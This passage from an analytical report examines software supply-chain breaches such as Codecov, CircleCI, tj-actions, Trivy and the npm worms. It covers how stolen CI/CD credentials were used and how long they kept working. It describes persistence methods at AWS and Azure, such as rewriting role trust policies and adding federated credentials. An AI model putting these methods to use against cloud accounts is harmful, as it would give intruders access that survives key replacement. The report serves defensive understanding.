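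TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, 61,764 repositories probed and at least 1,835 with confirmed theft. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later reported about 66,500 probes and 1,970 confirmed cases, or about 3% of the probes. Some coverage, including that headline, treated every probe as a malware attack.

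The Russian-language report *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) lists 8,093 repositories where the attackers planted the script, a figure between those for the probes and the confirmed thefts. In 7,309 of them the attackers altered an existing workflow, and in 771 they used an npm install script, which could also run on the computer of a developer who installed the package. They rarely added a new workflow. They used one bot account to change 28 repositories belonging to WebdriverIO, a tool for testing websites.

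The confirmed figure is a minimum because the attackers cleaned up quickly and researchers could see only public repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, the attackers reversed their change within a minute and deleted the workflow run and its logs. Often the only sign left was a gap in GitHub's sequence of run numbers. The script also tried to set up access to AWS and Azure that would keep working after the secrets were changed.

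Of the probes Aikido counted, 10,431 went to repositories that the compromised account did not own but could change as a collaborator or organisation member. A company could therefore become a target because an outside contributor had lost a token. Aikido found accounts with access to projects at Nextcloud, the US General Services Administration and France's beta.gouv.fr, but cautioned that this didn't prove the script had run there.

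### Tokens issued to the Fly.io app

Fly.io hosts web applications and can deploy a customer's code automatically whenever it changes on GitHub. When a customer connects the two accounts, GitHub issues tokens that let Fly.io's app act as that customer. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the wfx-loot attackers used some of these tokens. The Fly.io app appears in GitHub's records for 173 of the probes, from 19 accounts. The probes came in bursts, with four to seven unrelated accounts active within a second or two, which suggests one operator was running through a collection of tokens.

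The app's permissions to change code, control workflows and open pull requests were sufficient for the whole attack. Fly.io had a legitimate reason to ask for at least the pull request permission. It told customers in *Updated permissions for our GitHub app for our PaaS* that it wanted to propose adding its configuration file to their repositories.

StepSecurity does not know how the attackers got the tokens and has no evidence that anyone broke into Fly.io. A service like Fly.io normally keeps these tokens on its own systems, so theft from a customer's laptop is a less obvious explanation than it would be for a PAT. But the 19 accounts are only about 0.4% of those compromised, and a thief who had copied all of Fly.io's tokens could probably have used many more. Most of the campaign relied on other credentials, such as PATs.

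Fly.io reset every connection between its accounts and GitHub at 17:34 UTC on 12 November. Its status notice, *GitHub connections reset* (2026), told customers that their running applications were unaffected but that automatic deployments would fail until they reconnected to GitHub. The notice gave no reason for the reset and did not mention stolen tokens. Such a reset should stop tokens issued through the old connections from being used again, but it cannot affect the personal access tokens (PATs) used elsewhere in the campaign.

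Attackers have stolen tokens from connected services before. In April 2022, GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) disclosed that someone had used OAuth tokens issued to the hosting company Heroku and the build service Travis CI to download data from dozens of organisations, including npm. In October 2026, three weeks before wfx-loot began, an intruder at Railway, another hosting company, took linked-account tokens belonging to 1,852 users, some of them GitHub tokens, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The timing alone does not show that the Railway breach and wfx-loot are connected.

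### Which campaigns are connected?

The links between breaches are strongest where victims or investigators traced a particular credential from one system to the next. Other links are based on similar methods or shared victims.

| Earlier breach | Later attack | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, February 2026 | Trivy, March 2026 | Aqua's investigation of its credentials | Shown |
| Trivy, March 2026 | LiteLLM and Telnyx | Datadog's technical trace | Shown |
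| Trivy, March 2026 | Gheist | Wiz's identification of token sources | Shown for some tokens |
| TanStack | Nx Console, then GitHub | Accounts from Nx and GitHub | Shown |
| TanStack | Grafana Labs | Grafana's own investigation | Shown |
| GitHub's internal repositories | Megalodon | OX Security's assessment | Suspected |
| GhostAction, October 2026 | wfx-loot | Many of the same accounts | Suspected |

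Megalodon's first commits appeared at 11:36 UTC on 18 May, 54 minutes before the poisoned Nx Console extension that led to the GitHub breach became available. The attackers must therefore have had other tokens for at least those 54 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with OX Security's account, as reported in Phoenix Security's *MEGALODON_CI*, that Megalodon was a second wave that followed the theft of GitHub's internal repositories. The same group could still have carried out both attacks with credentials from earlier thefts, such as the one at TanStack a week before.

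TeamPCP's role at Trivy is also less certain than the path of the credentials. The malicious code contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua and Socket both acknowledge that the label could be false, but they consider the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

Aikido found that accounts hit by GhostAction in October were about 1,000 times more likely to appear in the wfx-loot campaign in November, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers put their script inside GhostAction's workflow file. Yet Aikido thinks different people were probably responsible, because the tools and servers differed. The wfx-loot attackers might have bought tokens that GhostAction had stolen, or both groups might have used an older collection of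 tokens.

Stolen GitHub accounts seem to pass between groups, or at least to be held by several groups at once. Wiz said Gheist's tokens also came from the logs of infostealers, which are programs that collect passwords and tokens from infected computers. It also saw activity on Gheist's accounts that did not fit the campaign. On 6 October, 391 accounts renamed about 1,461 repositories to advertise pirated software, and 166 of those accounts never appeared in Gheist's own activity. If several groups hold the same tokens, an overlap between their victims is weak evidence that they are working together.

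## Who uses the stolen credentials, and against whom?

An attacker can test thousands of stolen credentials automatically, but a person still has to decide which working logins to pursue. Evidence from Codecov and Trivy suggests that the attackers tried many keys and then concentrated on fewer victims. The tj-actions attackers did the reverse. They started with one company's project and turned to everyone else after the company shut them out.

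### What the Codecov attacker did with customers' keys

Five days after Codecov announced its breach, Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) quoted unnamed investigators as saying that the hackers had gained restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks. According to CPO Magazine, the attackers automated the copying of credentials and put extra effort into companies that make development software or provide technology services to many customers. The investigators gave IBM as an example. Computer Weekly's *Codecov supply chain attack has echoes of SolarWinds* reported that IBM said it had so far found no evidence of a problem, and that HPE was also checking its systems.

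One investigator thought the attackers could reach thousands of restricted networks through technology companies. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Codecov Supply Chain Attack May Hit Thousands*, emphasized this estimate of what was possible over the hundreds already reported.

Far fewer customers described effects publicly. Four companies had done so a month after the announcement, according to The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code*, and others followed.

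| Codecov customer | What the attacker reached or may have reached | Did the customer find that someone had used its credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp | The private key that signs the hashes of its downloads | No |
| Twilio | Probably a small number of email addresses | No |
| Confluent | Private GitHub repositories, read-only | Yes |
| Rapid7 | Some repositories for internal tools | Yes |
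| Monday.com | A read-only copy of its source code | Yes |
| Mercari | Source code that contained personal records | Yes |
| Coalition | Some GitHub repositories | Yes |

HashiCorp makes tools for managing cloud systems, and its key was potentially the most dangerous loss in the table. A thief who could also deliver a tampered file could have used the key to make the file pass as genuine. SecurityWeek's *Twilio, HashiCorp Among Codecov Supply Chain Hack Victims* reports that HashiCorp found no sign of this. The company still had to replace the key, and its *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) warned customers that they might have to update their verification process.

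The other losses mostly involved source code. Build jobs often hold a GitHub credential, and a program can copy every repository it opens without anyone choosing which code to take. The copied code can contain more credentials. Rapid7 (2021) had used the Codecov script on only one server, which built internal tools for its security-monitoring service, but the repositories the attacker opened contained internal credentials and alert data for some customers. Rapid7 found that the attacker had not changed any code or moved on to its production systems.

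Monday.com, which makes project-management software, disclosed in a stock-market filing that the attacker had accessed its source code. Tech Newsday's *Codecov Hackers Accessed Monday.com Source Code* (2021) quotes the company as saying that the attacker had also opened a file of links to forms its customers had published. The company found no tampering with its code.

The Japanese online marketplace Mercari (2021) gave the most detailed account. Its rules prohibited personal information and credentials in GitHub repositories, but the copied code contained both. There were about 27,900 personal and business records, and 17,085 of them concerned payments to users and included their bank account numbers. Mercari had not found any resulting harm to users by 21 May.

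According to Mercari, someone used its stolen credentials several times starting on 31 January, the first day of the tampering, and then intensively from 13 to 18 April. The attacker copied repositories from Coalition, a cyber-insurance company, on 12 April. Codecov had cut off the attacker's supply of new secrets on 1 April but did not tell customers until the 15th. The attacker may have realised that the existing secrets would soon stop working and hurried to use them. A warning in early April would have given Mercari and Coalition a chance to revoke their credentials before the mid-April activity.

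Both companies learned of the intrusion from GitHub, which contacted Coalition on 22 April and Mercari on 23 April. Coalition had already stopped using Codecov, and said the exposed credential might have been a read-only token that Codecov used to access Coalition's GitHub account. Mercari had started revoking credentials on 16 April, but did not know that anyone had copied its code until it received GitHub's logs. Unlike its customers, GitHub could see activity across many customers' accounts.

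Seven companies have been named, but there could still be hundreds of victims, since many companies have no duty to announce that someone read their source code. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, gave a higher figure of more than 1,000 affected Codecov customers. It did not explain where the number came from, and it may have counted customers whose secrets leaked even if nobody used them.

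It is harder to judge whether the attacker preferred technology suppliers. Most companies in the table sell software or online services, but so would most companies in a random selection of Codecov's customers, because they are companies that measure test coverage. The investigators may have seen better evidence, such as longer or repeated intrusions at particular companies, but they did not publish it.

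### Why CircleCI's count is a minimum

Fewer than five customers had reported misuse of their stolen secrets when CircleCI published its report in mid-January 2023. The theft had happened about three weeks earlier, and the company had told customers to replace their secrets just over a week earlier, so many would still have been checking their logs.

CircleCI could not look for misuse on its customers' behalf, because misuse shows up only in the customers' own accounts at services such as AWS. Some customers may not have kept the right logs. A customer may also replace all its credentials without investigating, which protects it from later misuse but leaves earlier misuse undiscovered. CircleCI would also not have counted a company that found an intrusion in February, or one that found it sooner and didn't tell CircleCI.

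A thorough investigation may find no misuse. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) reported no unauthorised access to the company's systems or software. HashiCorp still replaced every secret it had stored in CircleCI or connected to it, including the key that signs its Linux packages. This was the second time in less than two years that a breach at another company had made HashiCorp replace a signing key.

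The true number of CircleCI victims could therefore be four or several hundred, and the published count is little help in telling which. But the attackers probably did not launch obvious attacks on every customer right away, because many more companies would then have noticed locked files, large cloud bills or ransom demands within three weeks.

### The attempt on Coinbase

The tj-actions attackers chose Coinbase as their first victim before they had its credentials. Gil and colleagues found that one of the attackers' throwaway accounts had copied three of Coinbase's public projects within four minutes on 12 March 2025. The attackers then worked on only one of them, agentkit, which lets AI agents carry out cryptocurrency transactions.

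Five days earlier, Coinbase had added a workflow to agentkit that called tj-actions/changed-files by its v39 tag. In their own copy of agentkit, the attackers experimented with changing this workflow and with publishing a nightly release, an automatic early version of the software. They also practised with tags in their copy of changed-files, including v39.

They then used their stolen access to point the real v39 tag at code that looked specifically for Coinbase's repository. Other projects that used v39 would probably have noticed nothing. Coinbase's workflow ran the code at 15:10 UTC on 14 March and leaked a GitHub token with write access to agentkit.

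Coinbase had given the workflow every write permission available for the repository, so with a working token the attackers might have been able to alter agentkit and reach the developers who installed it. Gil and colleagues think the attackers were probably aiming for this kind of further compromise. But the attackers failed to use Coinbase's secrets or publish a package, and Coinbase said the attack had not damaged agentkit or any of its other assets. If the leaked token was only a temporary job token, its expiry could explain why they failed.

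An outside researcher warned Coinbase that its workflow was running malicious code. A maintainer deleted the workflow 87 minutes after the leak, at 16:37. At 16:57 the attackers moved all the tags of the changed-files action, which exposed its other users.

The 20-minute gap suggests that losing access to Coinbase prompted the wider attack, but Gil and colleagues list the attackers' reason as an open question. The attackers may have expected to lose access to changed-files too and decided to collect whatever they could. However, three days earlier they had encrypted the secrets they stole from SpotBugs, so printing these in public logs was an odd way to collect them.

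Or they may have wanted to hide the attempt on Coinbase among thousands of other leaks. If so, the plan backfired, because the wider attack brought in investigators, who identified Coinbase as the first target within six days. Without the wider attack, Coinbase might have deleted one workflow and the public might never have heard about the attempt.

### From Trivy's thieves to the extortionists

In the Trivy breach, attackers collected credentials from every job that ran the altered scanner, and different groups later had the victims' data. The European Commission is the best-documented case. CERT-EU (2026), the security team for EU institutions, reports that an attacker obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys on 19 March 2026, the day the attackers moved the Trivy tags. The key gave management rights over other Commission AWS accounts.

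The attacker used the stolen key the same day to run TruffleHog, a tool that searches for secrets and checks whether they work. The attacker also attached a new access key to an existing user, so revoking the stolen key alone would not have ended the intrusion. On 24 March, the Commission's security staff received alerts about unusual network traffic and possible misuse of the account, and the Commission disabled the keys the next day.

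By then the attacker had copied about 340 GB of data (91.7 GB compressed) from the service that hosts websites on the europa.eu domain. The data may concern up to 71 of the service's clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files connected with outgoing email, most of them automatic notices. CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had used the key's management rights to enter other Commission accounts or had tampered with any website.

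CERT-EU has high confidence that the key was stolen through Trivy. It gives three reasons: the Commission had been running a compromised version, the date of the theft fits, and the Trivy malware looked for AWS credentials. It does not report finding the Commission's key in the attackers' collection, so the evidence for this link is somewhat weaker than in cases where investigators traced a particular token.

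The extortion group ShinyHunters published the Commission's data on 28 March. The Trivy theft is attributed to TeamPCP, and CERT-EU does not explain how ShinyHunters got the data. ShinyHunters may have bought the data or the key, or the two groups may share members. Hartman called their relationship unclear and noted that TeamPCP's known partners were two other groups, Vect and LAPSUS$.

Vect runs ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Hartman cites a report by the threat-intelligence group VECERT that Vect and TeamPCP jointly attacked Sportradar, a Swiss sports-data company, after getting in through Trivy. The intruders reportedly exposed personal information on about 26,000 users, 23,169 athlete records and a list of 161 client organisations. They also reportedly exposed eight passwords for live databases and 328 pairs of keys for the company's platform, some of which could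 give access to Sportradar's partners. These details all come from VECERT and are less certain than CERT-EU's account of its own investigation.

LAPSUS$ published samples of data from Mercor, the contractor-supply company, including internal messages and recordings of contractors talking to an AI system. Someone also offered Mercor's data at auction. Mercor had confirmed a breach. LAPSUS$ also said it had data from the drug company AstraZeneca. About eight days later, AstraZeneca had neither confirmed nor denied this. Extortionists benefit from exaggerating what they hold, so their lists of victims are poor evidence until a victim or an investigator confirms them.

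This division of work makes sense because testing a credential takes much less time than exploiting it. In GitGuardian's sample from the November 2025 npm worm, roughly 3,700 leaked secrets still worked. A program could test the whole sample in an afternoon. A person who spent just one hour seeing what each working secret opened would need nearly two years of full-time work, and many of the secrets would have expired by then. A thief can avoid this problem by selling access, or by sharing the proceeds with groups that already know how to copy a company's data and negotiate a ransom.

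The buyer of stolen credentials may also choose which of the affected organisations to attack. When the Trivy attackers altered the scanner, they did not need to know that the Commission used it. They or their partners could look through the stolen keys afterwards and pick the organisations most likely to pay, or whose data would attract attention.

### Which attacks have been linked to states

No one has publicly attributed the Codecov, CircleCI or tj-actions breaches to a state. Commentators compared Codecov with the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian spies hid a backdoor in an update to network-management software in 2020, but a similar method does not identify the attacker. The tj-actions attackers' interest in a cryptocurrency company is equally consistent with North Korean groups and ordinary thieves.

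The evidence is much stronger for the compromise of Axios in March 2026. Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests, and its two main versions together get more than 180 million downloads a week. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and changed its email address. Between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC on 31 March, the attacker added a malicious package to the list of components that Axios installs.

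That package's install script put a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines and then tried to delete the evidence. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions. It could list the files in a folder and run further programs, so the attackers could infect many machines and look at each one before deciding what to do with it. The Shai-Hulud worm, by contrast, treated all its victims alike and published their secrets within minutes.

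The attackers would have needed to choose which infected machines to pursue. At the usual rate, Axios would have been downloaded more than three million times in those three hours. Most of those downloads would not have been the bad versions, because many projects pin an older one. A single build machine can also download the same package hundreds of times a day. Even if only one download in a thousand led to a newly infected machine, the attackers would have had over 3,000 to examine.

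Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, attributes the attack to a group it calls UNC1069 and describes as financially motivated and linked to North Korea. Part of its evidence is that the backdoor is an updated version of a tool Google had previously associated with the group. Both versions contact their server the same way, identify themselves with the same unusual browser name, and store files in the same temporary folders. Google also found that someone had connected to the attackers' server through a VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before.

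Another group with a copy of the code could imitate it, but would find it harder to reproduce the VPN connection too, so the two clues together support the link to UNC1069 better than either would alone. UNC1069's link to North Korea depends on Google's earlier investigations, and John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, still used the word "suspected" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). Hartman counted four security companies that attributed the attack to North Korea.

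Hultquist said North Korean hackers had historically used such attacks to steal cryptocurrency, as they did at Bybit. State-backed attackers may therefore want money rather than state secrets or industrial designs. Hartman noted that nobody had ruled out a connection between the Axios compromise and the credentials TeamPCP stole, but he reported no evidence of one.

Two cases from 2023 involve states and shared developer or administration systems, though neither began with a mass theft of secrets. TeamCity, made by JetBrains, is a build server that companies commonly run on their own machines. In September 2023, researchers disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach a TeamCity server take control of it without a password. In December, US, British and Polish agencies announced that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had been exploiting the flaw since September.

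The SVR, which also carried out the SolarWinds operation, could have used control of a build server to tamper with another company's software in the same way. The agencies had not seen it do so, though they had seen it install more backdoors and move further into victims' networks. The known victims seemed to have little in common except an unpatched TeamCity server, which suggests that spies, too, can break in wherever they find an opening and work out later whether the access is useful.

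North Korean attackers were more selective at JumpCloud, a company whose service manages employees' logins and computers. They got in through targeted phishing in June 2023 and used JumpCloud's own system to send commands to customers' machines. JumpCloud said the attack affected fewer than five customers and fewer than ten devices. Mandiant, which investigated one of the later intrusions, attributed the attack to a North Korean group that targets cryptocurrency companies. JumpCloud's count is similar to CircleCI's, but it is better evidence that the attackers chose only a handful of targets, because the commands passed through JumpCloud's system and the company could observe the misuse directly.

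### Could mass theft hide a selective attack?

An attacker can reach many organisations in order to spy on a few, as happened with SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered update, but by February 2021 the White House had counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to compromise. The other infections made it harder to work out which organisations the attackers were targeting.

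Mass theft of secrets could give spies similar cover. A company that learns it was one of hundreds of victims may replace its keys and assume that criminals were responsible. If it finds a strange login, it will probably blame the group in the news. When secrets leak publicly, as they did in the tj-actions and npm worm attacks, a spy can use them without having taken part in the theft.

The absence of any known case is only weak evidence that spies don't use these stolen credentials. Suppose a breach leaks working credentials from 1,000 companies, and criminals use them at 300 while a spy uses them at three. If each victim has a 10% chance of noticing, and one in five of those that notice tell the public, then each intrusion has a 2% chance of becoming known. On average, six of the criminals' victims would come forward. But there is about a 94% chance (0.98³) that none of the spy's victims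 would, so the public record would usually look the same whether or not the spy existed. An attacker who wanted only one AI company's model weights would be even harder to find this way.

But a mass theft is a risky cover for an attacker who still needs the stolen access, because it attracts researchers and prompts victims to replace their credentials, often within days. Coinbase's case shows how publicity can expose a selective attack, and the JumpCloud attackers managed without such cover. A careful spy would do better to use the important credential first or take advantage of someone else's mass theft. Nothing published about these breaches shows that an attacker staged a mass theft as a distraction.

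Companies such as GitHub and Amazon hold the most useful evidence, because their logs record how the same attacker behaved towards many customers. An investigator could list every company whose stolen credential still worked, then see which ones the attacker returned to after the first automated check. Suppose that 5% of the listed companies make developer tools, and the attacker returned to 20 companies. If the attacker had picked those 20 at random, about one would be a toolmaker. If 12 were, the choice was almost certainly not random. Investigators could test the Codecov investigators' claim about technology suppliers in the same way, using Codecov's customers as the basis for comparison.

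The logs could also show that someone besides the known criminals was using the same credential. A person who logged in from different servers, used different tools and opened only one project would stand out from a program that copied everything, much as the pirated-software adverts stood out to Wiz on the accounts in the Gheist campaign. The two patterns of use would not identify a state as the second user.

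A researcher could test in advance whether attackers prefer certain victims by planting decoy credentials, which open nothing valuable and raise an alarm when used. If identical decoys appeared to belong to a bank, a games studio and an AI company, an indiscriminate attacker should try all of them and explore them equally. An attacker who tried every decoy once but kept returning to the AI company's would have shown a preference, even without stealing anything.

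## How long do exposed secrets keep working?

An attacker who steals thousands of credentials and then spends weeks choosing among the victims needs those credentials to keep working, and many do. A month after the npm worm of November 2025, about half the cloud credentials it had leaked were still valid, but nearly all the leaked GitHub tokens had stopped working.

### How to test a key without misusing it

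To test a leaked key, a researcher usually sends it to the service that issued it with a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the service returns that information, the key works. The researcher doesn't need to open any files or change anything.

This approach does not suit every secret. A database password may work only inside the owner's network, and trying it would mean logging in to somebody else's database. An SSH key doesn't identify the servers that accept it. Some tokens work only once, so testing one could break the owner's application. GitGuardian (2026) found that vendors provide no validation method for about 46% of critical leaked secrets.

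GitGuardian and Google got around this for some private keys by comparing a million leaked keys with the public logs of website certificates (GitGuardian, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 4.5% matched a trusted certificate, and roughly half of those keys had leaked while the certificate was valid. In September 2025, 2,600 of the certificates were still valid.

If an exposed key fails a test, the owner may have revoked it after the leak, the key may have stopped working years before the leak, or the service may accept it only from certain network addresses. The share of secrets reported as "still valid" therefore depends heavily on whether researchers divide by every secret they found or only by those that worked when first tested.

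### What researchers measured after the npm attacks

| Attack | Source | Secrets tested | Date of test | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | GitGuardian | 2,349 of all kinds | About 27 August 2025 | About half |
| Nx | Wiz | GitHub tokens, from over 1,000 victims' data | 28 August, morning | Almost 90% |
| Nx | Wiz | The same | 29 August, evening | Almost 80% |
| Nx | Wiz | The same | After GitHub's mass revocation, by 30 August | About 5% |
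| Nx | Wiz | npm tokens | After 31 August | Over 40% |
| Shai-Hulud, November | GitGuardian | 33,185 of all kinds | By 27 November 2025 | 11% |
| Shai-Hulud, November | Wiz | npm tokens | 1 December | Over 60% |
| Shai-Hulud, November | Wiz | npm tokens | 28 December | Under 10% |
| Shai-Hulud, November | Wiz | GitHub tokens | 28 December | Under 5% |
| Shai-Hulud, November | Wiz | Cloud credentials | 28 December | About 50% |

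The GitHub tokens from the Nx attack give the clearest measurement. The malware used each victim's token to create the repository that displayed the stolen data, so every token worked when it was stolen. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that almost 90% were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed those repositories. Over the next day and a half, the number fell by roughly 7% or 8% a day. GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, after which only about 5% still worked. GitGuardian (2025) found a lower share still valid on about 27 August because it tested every kind of secret, including some that may have expired before the theft.

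The delay allowed the attackers to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories, while Wiz counted over 6,700. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. That was about ten times as many valid secrets as it had found in the original leak.

Nearly 100 npm tokens from the Nx leak were still valid when Wiz published its analysis, despite GitHub's mass revocation. Wiz and Datadog Security Labs both trace the first Shai-Hulud attack to tokens left over from that leak. There is no comparable test of how many secrets stolen in the first Shai-Hulud attack kept working.

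Many of the secrets in the November wave may already have been useless when the worm found them, and GitGuardian could check validity only where that was technically possible. The 11% figure therefore does not mean that owners revoked the other 89% within three days. Wiz's data has the same problem. Wiz could verify only about 2.5% of its unfiltered values, or roughly 10,000. More than half of these were login tokens designed to expire quickly, and only 25 such tokens still worked by 1 December.

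Wiz's later test covered data from more than 12,000 machines and separated the secrets by type. GitHub and npm tokens had mostly stopped working by 28 December, but hundreds of long-lived cloud keys still worked. If all the cloud keys worked on 24 November, losing half of them in 34 days means that about 2% of the remaining keys stopped working each day. Wiz also found more than 200 valid keys for OpenAI and Gemini, and dozens for tools such as Slack and Cloudflare.

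Part of the difference is probably who can revoke the secret. GitHub can revoke its own tokens without waiting for each owner, but a cloud provider that cancels a customer's key might shut down the customer's website. After the CircleCI breach, Atlassian, which runs Bitbucket, helped CircleCI replace all its customers' Bitbucket tokens in under four hours. AWS notified customers whose keys might be affected, which took until 12 January, and the customers still had to replace the keys themselves.

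The November worm exposed credentials that Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet company, used to publish its browser extension in the Chrome Web Store, and a GitHub token with wide administrative rights. A month later, thieves released a malicious update to the extension and stole about $7 million from its users. Trust Wallet said it had "high confidence" that the theft was likely related to the worm. Wiz confirmed that the credentials were in the leaked data but did not establish which one the thieves used.

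No similar test seems to be available for tj-actions. About three-quarters of the secrets that GitGuardian counted there were temporary job tokens, which would have expired on their own. How long the others stayed valid is unknown. The Trivy breach of March 2026 provides only an example of tokens that kept working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that Wiz traced some of the tokens in the Gheist campaign to that breach, so they had apparently worked for about six months after the theft.

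### Before and after disclosure

All of these tests took place after the attacks became public. Until an attack is public, owners usually have no reason to revoke a stolen secret, so it stops working only if it expires or someone happens to replace it. This period lasted up to 74 days for Codecov's customers and about two weeks for CircleCI's.

Suppose a thief takes 1,000 working secrets, and after disclosure the owners revoke 5% of the remaining ones each day. After *t* days, 1,000 × 0.95*ᵗ* still work: about 490 after 14 days, 215 after 30 days and 46 after 60 days.

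The thief's opportunity depends on how many secrets work and for how long. If one secret that works for one day counts as one secret-day, the thief in this example has about 20,000 secret-days during the clean-up (1,000 ÷ 0.05), when owners revoke 5% of the still-working secrets each day. A two-week delay before disclosure adds 14,000, and a 74-day delay adds 74,000. Announcing the breach ten days sooner would reduce the total by 10,000 secret-days, as would getting owners to revoke 10% a day instead of 5%.

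Codecov's customers would have done somewhat better than the 74-day case, because the attacker collected their secrets gradually. If the thefts were spread evenly over the 60 days before Codecov restored its script, the attacker had held the average secret for about 44 days at disclosure. The calculation also gives every day equal weight, but a thief who tests every secret immediately may do most of the damage in the first few days.

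Assuming a constant rate also underestimates how many secrets still work in later months. Suppose the owners of 700 secrets revoke 10% of those still working each day, and the owners of the other 300 never revoke theirs. After two weeks, about 460 secrets still work, which is close to the first example, but after 60 days about 300 still work instead of 46. A test in the first two weeks could easily miss this difference.

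### Secrets that still work years later

GitGuardian's annual tests suggest that many owners never revoke exposed secrets. In January 2026 it retested secrets that it had found in public GitHub repositories and confirmed as valid in earlier years. It reported that 64% of the secrets from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025.

Nearly 70% of the secrets in the 2022 group still worked a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working during 2025. In the 2025 group, 23% stopped working within a year. Owners who revoke a secret seem to mostly do so early.

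These percentages may not apply to secrets stolen from a build service. When a developer accidentally publishes a key, GitGuardian emails them, and it sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. But the developer may have abandoned the project, and there is no public incident to prompt a clean-up. After a breach like CircleCI's, the vendor contacts every customer, security teams get involved and platforms may cancel tokens themselves. Many CI/CD secrets are also temporary.

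But a build secret is more likely to be in active use, which makes it valuable to a thief and awkward to replace. When GitGuardian scanned company servers left open to the internet, it found that 60% of the cloud credentials in Docker images were valid, compared with 47% of those in GitLab repositories. It concluded that working credentials were more common closer to production. The November worm, after which 50% of cloud keys still worked a month later, is therefore a better guide to a build service breach than public GitHub, where 64% still worked years later, though the worm was only one incident.

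### Why owners leave stolen secrets in place

Some owners of stolen secrets don't know about the theft. After the Nx attack, the project's team posted warnings in the repositories that held the stolen data, but those repositories were often in developers' personal accounts, where their employers would not see the warnings. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they had not heard about the theft before. GitGuardian now lets developers check whether a secret has leaked without revealing it, by comparing its hash with hashes from the leaks, but they still need a reason to check.

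Direct warnings do not always work either. After matching the leaked private keys to certificates, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates were eventually revoked because the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued them.

A company that knows about a theft may not know who owns the secret or what depends on it. The same key can be in build settings, several repositories, a container image and a supplier's system. In the November data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. An engineer who finds seven of them and revokes the key could cause an outage in whatever uses the eighth. GitGuardian says many teams do nothing because they can't reliably replace a secret without breaking something. GitGuardian sells tools for managing secrets, so it has an interest in this problem, but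 its retests at least show that the keys still work.

Teams usually avoid an outage by creating a second key, moving every program to it and then revoking the first. The stolen key keeps working until that last step, which a team may postpone indefinitely if one program is hard to update. It can also be hard to confirm that the move is complete. After its breach, CircleCI had to add a feature that showed when a customer had last updated certain stored variables.

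Replacing secrets too early can also fail, because an intruder who still has access may take the new ones. This may have happened at Trivy. CircleCI began replacing GitHub tokens four days before it cut off the compromised employee's access, and later told customers that only secrets entered after 5 January could be considered secure. A customer who followed this advice would have had to repeat any replacement made over the New Year, although those early replacements may have been safe, since the company saw no intruder activity after the theft.

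### Access that survives new keys

Even if a company replaces every stolen secret, the attacker may have used one to create another way in. The wfx-loot script of November 2026 tried this at AWS and Azure.

An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily, and its trust policy lists who may do so. According to Help Net Security, the script rewrote a role's trust policy to accept any AWS account. The attackers could then use their own account to request the victim's role and receive new temporary credentials. Replacing the victim's keys would not stop this, because the attackers no longer need those keys.

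The Azure method used OIDC federation, which lets an Azure application keep a list of outside workflows that it trusts to sign in. The script added entries to this list, called federated credentials, for the compromised repository, so that its workflows could sign in even after the company had replaced every token. The attackers would still need to run a workflow there, but another contributor's stolen GitHub token could let them do that.

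A company has to find and remove each of these changes in every cloud account the affected workflows could reach. The script also created new long-lived AWS keys, which a company would miss if it replaced only the keys it knew about. No one has published a count of the victims where any of this succeeded.

### How few repositories were cleaned

The GhostAction attackers could evidently still write to repositories they had already compromised, because the owners had left the original access in place. Four days after the campaign was first reported in September 2025, the attackers pushed about 500 more commits. GitGuardian found only 14 newly compromised repositories among the targets, and most of the others had been hit before.

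The campaign returned in August 2026. By 5 October, owners had cleaned only 124 of 772 affected repositories, or 16%, according to ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, which draws on GitGuardian's research. In 92 cases, the attackers' workflows from September 2025 were still in place, and the attackers reused them by changing where they sent the secrets.

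The 16% measures how many repositories were cleaned, which is not the same as the share of secrets revoked. An owner might cancel the stolen token but leave a harmless file behind, or delete the file without realising that the token still works. GitHub's controls had also stopped most of the August and September workflows from running, so owners may have had no visible damage to investigate. The wfx-loot figures have a similar limitation. Aikido found that 92% of the attackers' test pull requests were still open, and Cybernews quotes it as saying that this "suggests most owners haven't noticed".

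If a victim deletes the planted workflow and replaces the secrets it could read, the attacker still has the GitHub credential used to plant it, and other groups may hold copies. According to Help Net Security, Wiz therefore advises Gheist's victims to revoke the tokens that pushed the malicious commits and replace every secret available to an affected repository.

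## How much do pinning, immutable releases and approval holds prevent?

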